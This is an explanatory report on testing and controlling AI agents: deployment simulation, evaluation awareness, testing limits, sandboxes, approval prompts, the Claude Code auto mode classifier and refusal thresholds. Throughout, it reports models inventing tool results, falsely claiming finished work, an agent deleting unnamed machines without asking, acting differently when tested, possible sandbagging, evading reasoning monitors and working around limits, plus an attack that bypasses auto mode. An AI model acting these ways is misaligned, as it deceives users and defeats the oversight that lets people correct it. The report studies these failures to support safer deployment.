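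When grading requires interpreting an agent's behavior, developers mostly use another AI model, which reads the trajectory and applies written criteria. Both the model and the criteria can be wrong. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.4, scores fell on a test of whether a monitor could spot misconduct from the model's reasoning. OpenAI's staff read the disputed runs and found that the monitor flagged anything that looked suspicious, while the test's grader counted only one specific kind of misconduct. This mismatch probably explains much of the apparent decline. OpenAI withdrew that test and another with a similar fault until it could repair them.

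People can settle such disputes, but they work slowly and miss things in long trajectories. Because human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks that leave a detectable trace when an agent takes them, so that a program can do the grading. This works well for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may find one that nobody planted. A sensible arrangement is to use programs wherever they can check the outcome, AI judges for the rest, and people to check a sample of the judges' decisions.

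Standards for what counts as a pass are less developed than the graders that score agents. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, and that teams set acceptable failure rates project by project. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered matters such as security, privacy and performance.

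System cards tend to compare a new model with the previous one. This is easy and catches deterioration, but a model that improves on the last one may still be unsafe. Lower scores also don't always prevent a release. thezvi noticed that some of Mythos 5.2's scores for handling harmful requests had slipped, and Anthropic released it anyway. The size of the drop didn't worry him, and he suspects that the criteria were often wrong, rather than the model. He objects more strongly to the biology and hacking tests, and asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. If nobody can answer that before the test, the result can't do much to stop a release.

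A better pass mark would be based on how much harm a customer can tolerate. If the shop's agent does 200 jobs a day and the shop will accept one serious unauthorised action a year, the agent needs a failure rate below 1 in 73,000. To show that with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 220,000 realistic runs without a failure, roughly 120 times the number of scenarios in Anthropic's sandbox test. For failures that serious, a developer can use tests to reject an agent, but also needs to limit what an agent can reach before trusting one that passes.

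## How well do tests predict what an agent will do in use?

Pre-release tests are better at comparing models than at forecasting how a model will behave in use. For example, an online shop can't use an agent's rate of destructive actions in OpenAI's simulated workplaces to estimate how often the agent will damage the shop's database.

In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why tests can be poor predictors of behaviour in use. First, tests measure only the failures somebody thought to test for. Second, testers pick hard or hostile prompts that are likely to cause a failure, so the cases don't represent typical use. Third, models often recognise that they are being tested, known as evaluation awareness, and this may change how they behave.

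### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's alternative, which it published in June 2026, is deployment simulation. It works like this:

1. Sample past conversations. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent use of an existing model, keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. Regenerate the next reply with the new model.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before. Software does this search.
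4. Freeze the measurements. For each kind of misbehaviour, the team fixes the instructions for an AI grader, so that nobody can adjust the definition later to suit the results.
5. Forecast the rates. If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 regenerated replies, the forecast for the new model is 20 per 100,000.
6. Check after release, by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

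The last step is unusual. Real use can show that a forecast of 20 per 100,000 was badly wrong, but it can't disprove an ordinary test score, because the score isn't a definite prediction about real use.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four launches between August 2025 and March 2026, after removing identifying details. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as harassment, and others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, Codex and anything with an attached file, so the main results are about chat.

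### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers first checked whether deployment simulation could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing hard-prompt tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 comparable cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the hard-prompt tests in 7.

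Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in one category, extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the prompts predicted no change at any of the three launches, while the real rate changed by a factor of between 2.5 and 18. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and hard prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller lead for simulation. Nine of the 13 cases were also retrospective, as only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were fixed before the researchers looked at the outcomes.

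OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less informative than the typical error because the real rates ranged from less than 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, and over a range that wide, forecasts can be wrong by a factor of two and still correlate strongly.

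Here are some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, all per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have completed unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
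| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the rate almost exactly. But in the third row and the last two, the developer would have done better to assume that nothing would change.

The overall result was similar. The simulation beat the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, no evidence of a gain). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues reasonably point out that large changes matter most. But a forecast of "no change" is bound to do badly on categories selected because their rates changed, and nobody knows before launch which categories those will be. To their credit, the researchers registered this comparison in advance and corrected a copying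 error in their data even though the correction made their method look worse.

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find out why, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and users were then the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation itself. Most of the large errors came from the simulation, in which OpenAI had generated replies with different software from what it uses to serve customers. OpenAI has since fixed this. The researchers calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This estimate comes from the same launch, so a new forecast would be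 better evidence.

A search of simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is the only test of the method so far, because the researchers knew of no other new kind of misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires only its text, but an agent's next step also depends on files, databases and websites that have changed since the original run. OpenAI often can't recreate their earlier state exactly, and running an unreleased model on the live versions could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

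Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes what the real tool would probably have returned. They used about 120,000 trajectories of OpenAI employees working with Codex on GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company.

To measure realism, they showed a judge, also an AI model, two continuations of the same trajectory and asked which was real. If the judge can't tell the difference, it has to guess, and picks the simulated one 50% of the time. At first it did so only 11.6% of the time, so it was spotting the fake in about 88% of cases. The figure rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator four things:

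- the original trajectory, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including failures such as a service being down
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run many commands
- a database of past commands and what came back
- read-only access to network services

With access to the code, the simulator could often look up file contents that it previously had to make up.

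A score of 49.5% shows that this judge could not tell the difference, but a better judge might. The original trajectory also becomes less useful as the new model departs from what the old one did, and developers most need to see those departures. Some more direct evidence of accuracy comes from OpenAI. When it simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding work, the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted higher rates in most categories.

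The method can also find specific failures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a simulation of internal work in which a user authorised the agent to delete three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. Few testers would have thought to write a test for this. OpenAI used simulations of internal Codex work again before it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

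### Can models tell a test from real use?

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 finished trajectories and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also counted how often the model had reasoned during the task about how it was being overseen or scored, which they call metagaming.

| Material | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
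| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal) | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 29% |

The model recognised ordinary tests of every kind 99 to 100% of the time, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Simulated conversations look real because everything except the last reply comes from a real conversation.

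A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In SWE-Bench, GPT-5.2's reasoning contained no mention that somebody might be testing its alignment. The tests for scheming are more worrying, because this possibility came up in the model's reasoning in 27% of runs and developers rely on these tests to detect deception.

Newer models seem to be more aware of being tested. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic told customers at the launch of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company therefore also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testers, and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings.

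Interpretability tools can detect a model's awareness that it is being tested, even when the model doesn't mention it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's system card. An investigator with such tools reviewed transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

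cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed those choices, in either direction or size. This is a good objection. If the model merely became more careful in 43% of audits, the audits make it look too safe, but the figure doesn't reveal whether it would otherwise have done something slightly careless or something dangerous.

Even these tools may miss some evaluation awareness. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The report adds that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which would undermine capability thresholds as well as safety scores. OpenAI has the same problem, and its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in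 GPT-6 Astra.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The most striking evidence that models behave differently when they know they are being tested comes from a small experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used the line that had looked most revealing in earlier experiments.

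If awareness had lowered Mythos 5.2's score in Anthropic's sandbox test by the same factor of nearly five, its rate without that effect would be about 15% instead of 3.1%. That would still be a modest improvement on Mythos 5.1's 21%. Nobody has measured the actual factor for that test. It could be negligible or larger than five.

Other studies disagree about whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises several. One found that adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning had little effect on its answers, while another found that such thoughts made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the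 others. This is a correlation, and more obvious hazards may have caused both the suspicion and the caution. Suspicion also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but poured the liquid anyway.

Counting how often models mention a test isn't enough to show whether awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models which have learned about evaluations during training may behave more safely in them without mentioning a test. OpenAI's training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, and *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) warns that this awareness may account for some of the improvement. It argues that once a model has behaved differently in test-like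 settings, developers should restrict their safety claims accordingly. Under that rule, Anthropic could say that Mythos 5.2 rarely left a weakened sandbox in its tests, but would need other evidence to say the same about a customer's sandbox.

### How rare a harm can testing find?

Even a perfectly realistic simulation has the same limit as the earlier example of 10,000 test tasks without a destructive command, and a general formula gives it for any number of runs. If a failure has probability p in each run, and runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

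(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The table applies this to a harm that occurs once in ten million runs.

| Runs without a failure | What they rule out, with 95% confidence | Chance that this many runs would include the one-in-ten-million harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 (about the size of Anthropic's sandbox test) | Rates above 1 in 600 | 0.02% |
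| 120,000 (OpenAI's coding trajectories) | Rates above 1 in 40,000 | 1.2% |
| 1.3 million (all of OpenAI's ChatGPT sample) | Rates above about 1 in 430,000 | 12% |
| 30 million | Rates above 1 in 10 million | 95% |

A harm that occurs once in ten million runs is nearly impossible to detect before launch, but if customers together start ten million runs a day, it will happen about once a day. That rate might be tolerable for some harms, such as an email sent to the wrong person, but it clearly isn't for an attack on a hospital's network.

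In practice, the limits are worse than 3/n. With about 700,000 conversations, the formula gives a limit of 1 in 233,000, but Williams and colleagues expected to reliably discover a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 replies. This is because they assumed that their search needed ten examples to detect a pattern. OpenAI puts the limit for measuring a behaviour at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

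The formula also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. OpenAI's graders detect many kinds of dishonesty by reading the model's reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading that kind of monitoring in some tests, according to the card quoted by thezvi.

Future use must also resemble the sample. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. New tools are a bigger problem, because no old trajectory contains a request to use them, however many are replayed. Replaying the next reply also doesn't show how a model will behave after days of unsupervised work. OpenAI's long-running model failed during such work in ways its earlier tests had missed.

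Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves deleting data, and the one-in-ten-million harm occurs only in those runs. Its rate within them is 1 in 10,000, so testers would need 30,000 deletion runs, instead of 30 million ordinary runs, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This reduction depends on knowing where the harm occurs. If half of it comes from runs that delete nothing, testing only deletion runs will miss that half, however many are tested.

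## What limits are placed on an agent in use, and what do they cost?

Because tests can miss rare failures, developers also limit what an agent can do once people are using it. Most of these limits are built into the product around the model, so they can still prevent damage when the model makes a mistake. Each limit makes the agent slower, less capable or more work to run.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe many of them in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, based partly on what AI companies already do. For the online shop's coding agent, the main limits would work like this:

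| Limit | What it means for the shop's agent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can read orders but not change them | Someone has to grant more access when a task needs it |
| Separate identity | It has its own account, not the engineer's | Staff have to issue, renew and cancel accounts |
| Sandbox | It works on a copy of the code, without internet access | Some tasks fail or need extra set-up |
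| Confirmation | It waits for approval before it changes an invoice | The engineer's time and attention |
| Action log | The system records every command and result | The shop has another store of sensitive data to protect |
| Undo | The shop can reverse a whole run | Storage, and possibly the loss of later work |
| Blocking or rerouting | A second model stops risky actions, or a weaker model answers risky requests | Some legitimate work fails or gets worse results |

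### Least privilege and sandboxes

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its current task. Companies have long done this for ordinary software by setting a program's permissions once. Bengio and colleagues want an agent's permissions to change with its task. The shop's agent could read the orders table while it fixes the tax bug, lose that access afterwards, and need someone's approval before editing an invoice. Limiting how fast the agent can act also gives someone time to notice a problem. If it can change only 20 invoices an hour, it would need 50 hours to ruin a thousand.

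The main drawback of limiting an agent's permissions is that somebody has to predict what each task requires. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent stops and waits. Broad permissions are easier to set up but protect much less. In its advice on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, Huawei Cloud warns companies "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

A sandbox applies the same principle to the agent's whole environment. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's argument that a sandbox must restrict both files and network access, because a compromised agent could use either one to get around limits on the other. OpenAI's Codex has no network access by default and can edit files only in its current workspace. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain. Each new ability needs configuring, and any task that needs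 the network breaks the isolation.

### Separate identities, logs and undo

If the shop's agent deletes the table while using the engineer's account, the records will show that the engineer deleted it. With its own account, the agent can present credentials that identify it, name the engineer it is working for, list what it may do, and expire when the job ends. Giving agents their own accounts mostly adds administrative work. A large job may create and discard dozens of short-lived agents, which makes permanent credentials impractical. The shop also needs a rule for agents still running after the engineer who authorised them logs off.

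An action log should contain enough detail for someone to reconstruct a run, including each tool the agent used, the settings it chose and the result. The log needs protection because it may contain customers' addresses, and because an agent or attacker who could edit it could hide a mistake. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish between reconstructing a run and understanding it. A complete log with 5,000 entries may be of little use to an engineer who has ten minutes to find out what went wrong.

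The companion report recommends that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent, using controls that the agent can't tamper with. A complete stop isn't always the best response, since it could leave half the shop's invoices with the new tax rate and half with the old one. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework therefore proposes first slowing the agent's tool use, then cutting off its access to sensitive resources, and finally shutting it down.

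Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse them as a unit. The shop could then undo an entire invoice correction instead of finding each change. But if the agent makes its changes at noon and customers place 50 orders before anyone notices, restoring the database to its state just before the changes would erase those orders. The shop also can't undo a sent email or a data leak, so it has to prevent those mistakes.

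### When should an agent ask first?

One way to prevent mistakes is to have the agent ask a person before it acts. Operator, an early browsing agent from OpenAI, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Singapore's government framework for agents recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has marked as off limits.

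Asking for approval only before irreversible actions takes far less of the user's time than asking before every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool actions by agents that the company's customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would need approval about eight times. If each decision takes ten seconds, the user would spend 80 seconds on approvals, compared with nearly three hours for approving all 1,000 actions.

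Claude estimated the 0.8% figure by judging each action separately, so the figure doesn't count a series of reversible actions that together cause irreversible harm, as in the earlier example of the shop's notes file.

### How people supervise agents in practice

In the same February 2026 study, Anthropic looked at how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

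| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that it came partly from users trusting the agent with larger jobs.

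Anthropic interprets the results to mean that new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users who interrupt more often don't necessarily catch more dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, where it needs more help.

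People also seem to supervise agents less when the work is more complex. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. In Claude Code, the agent partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but an agent won't ask if it doesn't realise it has misunderstood.

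For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers supervised their agents by setting limits and instructions beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent, and they discussed reviewing most. They found reviewing hard because they had not written the code themselves and had to check it again after every correction.

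Many of them took shortcuts when reviewing:

- They treated the agreed plan as evidence of what the agent had actually done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

The last shortcut is the most worrying, because people check least where they are least likely to notice a mistake. One developer, describing how they accepted an agent's use of an unfamiliar software library, said, "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Others were much stricter, and one read and approved every line of code meant for serious use. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Watching an agent work may matter more for today's longer runs, but it also takes more time.

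### Why people approve almost everything

People who see the same kind of request many times a day tend to stop reading it, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts. That doesn't prove they were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they seem to pay attention when asked about the direction of the work.

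A controlled experiment provides better evidence. A research company hired by Anthropic gave 1,053 professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore made refusals less likely, but it can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early in a session.

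The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful at work. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual.

Constant approval prompts can also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. A company that counts these prompts as a safeguard should therefore find out how many of its staff still see them.

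### How auto mode replaces approvals

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It replaces most approval prompts with an automated check:

1. Fixed rules let through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project.
2. A classifier, here a second AI model, quickly checks every other action and flags anything that might be dangerous.
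3. If it flags an action, the classifier considers it again, this time reasoning about the action before deciding.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and a prompt injection on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also has less context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user didn't name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

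In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

Anthropic measured both kinds of error on an earlier version:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
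| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

An agent that takes 200 harmless actions would have about 17 blocked with only the first check, and fewer than one on average with both. The second check makes long runs practical, but it also lets through more of the actions the first check would have stopped.

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up some code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

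Auto mode did better on the commands from the experiment with the 1,053 testers, blocking 89% of them. This was probably an easier test, because those commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user had asked for. Comparing the results command by command gives a good idea of what human review would add:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
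| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone caught 89.0% of dangerous commands, and adding the human testers would have raised that to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught six, so people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

In the earlier example, a company's agents issued one destructive command a day, and an approval step that missed 10% of these commands led to one unrecoverable loss about every 200 days. That interval would be about 23 days at the testers' miss rate of 86% and about 180 days at auto mode's 11%.

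Anthropic also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because people chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for risky work. Business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but they also chose the mode, and people who adopt a new feature early may be more productive anyway.

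Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He objects that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic had commissioned an outside test in which no prompt injection succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation. The test is also little evidence of auto mode's own effect, because the same models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks without it. Later in August, Willison (2026) wrote about security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says he found an attack that gets past auto mode 80% of the time.

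Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Where possible, this is a better defence because it doesn't depend on a classifier recognising an attack. But the shop's agent needs access to the real orders to investigate the tax bug.

Auto mode is a clear improvement for someone who approves everything or has turned the checks off. Anthropic says it is arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews each action, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The shop could reasonably use auto mode for work on a copy of its code, give the agent a read-only database account, and have an engineer make any change to real invoices.

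### How strict should a block be?

Developers also use classifiers to screen what people ask a model to do. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handle most requests about biology and chemistry, and those its classifiers flagged as related to hacking. Users still got an answer, but from a model that could give less help with an attack.

A classifier like this estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks it. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. These numbers are invented:

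| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 50,000 |
| Loose | 10 | 5,000 |

The loose threshold wrongly blocks 45,000 fewer legitimate requests than the strict one but lets through nine more harmful ones, or one for every 5,000 legitimate requests it spares. The strict threshold is therefore better if missing a harmful request does more than 5,000 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a legitimate one. That is easily true for help with a biological weapon, but it may not be for help with a minor prank.

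Anthropic chose a strict threshold for Fable 5's safeguards, which it said triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Some of the blocks were on clearly harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" was enough to get a weaker model.

The rate can also be much higher for long agent runs, even when the average is under 5%. If one request in 2,000 triggers a block, about 5% of sessions with 100 requests will have at least one block, compared with 39% of sessions with 1,000 requests.

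Blocks meant to prevent harm can also make an agent worse at unrelated work. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so the gap between their scores shows how much Fable's safeguards reduce its performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, because its hacking safeguards triggered on tasks that didn't involve hacking. It also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 happened while the fallback model was answering. Rerouting requests to a weaker model can therefore make a product easier to attack if that model is also worse at resisting manipulation.

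Some customers respond by using other models. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models says that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks. Anthropic also planned to secretly give worse answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, but it dropped the secrecy after a backlash. Visible limits are better for agents too, because an engineer who doesn't know that a weaker model took over halfway through a job can't work out why it went wrong.

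A developer can reduce wrong blocks by loosening the classifier's threshold or by building a better classifier, but only a better classifier can do so without missing more harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote its classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it on new examples, which cut biology-related reroutes by about 85%. The classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as well as professional research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Organisations that Anthropic has vetted can apply for a version with fewer of these blocks.

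Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and about 40% for biology. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before, which would make this an improvement rather than a looser threshold. Customers can't verify this, because they notice when a model refuses to explain protein but can't tell how many harmful requests got through. Developers therefore hear far more complaints about strict safeguards than about weak ones, and need to measure how many harmful requests get through before they loosen their safeguards.

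### Failing the task instead of breaking a rule

The controls in the Singapore companion report are for agents that malfunction or are compromised or misused. Bengio and colleagues say these controls don't address agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals. Limits also work less well if the model tries to get around them. During internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around product limits in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, but an agent may produce hundreds of responses in one run.

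Developers can also instruct the agent to respect limits. When auto mode blocks an action, for example, the agent receives an instruction not to try to get around the block. According to Anthropic, if the blocks continue and there is no user to ask, Claude Code ends the run with the task unfinished.

Badly chosen limits cause more trouble when an agent respects them, because it won't work around them. If someone at the shop forgets to give the agent access to the table of tax rates, the agent should leave the bug unfixed and explain why. The engineer then has to correct the permissions and restart the job.

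## How do developers decide whether the benefits of release justify the risks?

After a developer has tested an agent and set its limits, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough to release. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has most of the power over that decision. The choice is rarely a simple yes or no, because a company can also wait or release the agent to some customers first.

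### OpenAI's three stages

Under the current process OpenAI described on 18 November 2026, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to each new stage. It starts in research, where staff train and test it in sandboxes. It then moves to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment, where customers get it.

While a new coding model is still in research, for example, OpenAI can't yet be confident how it will behave, so it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. At the first review, OpenAI decides whether the evidence is good enough to relax that containment. If it is, employees can connect the model to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news account. From then on, OpenAI depends more on the model's good behaviour and on live monitoring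 for attempts to get around security limits or send data to the wrong place.

The second review covers use by customers. OpenAI knows much less about their systems than about its own, and some customers will try to misuse the model. In each review, the company asks whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. It could therefore approve a model for use in a sandbox but not on a customer's computer.

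A single review before public release would come too late, because a model can harm outsiders while only staff are using it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the July breach of Hugging Face to an aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Models in internal use also help build their successors. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, so a fault that an internal review misses could end up in later models or in the tests used to check them.

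### Who makes the decision?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets the rules for the company's most serious decisions. OpenAI said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, but has since announced a rewrite.

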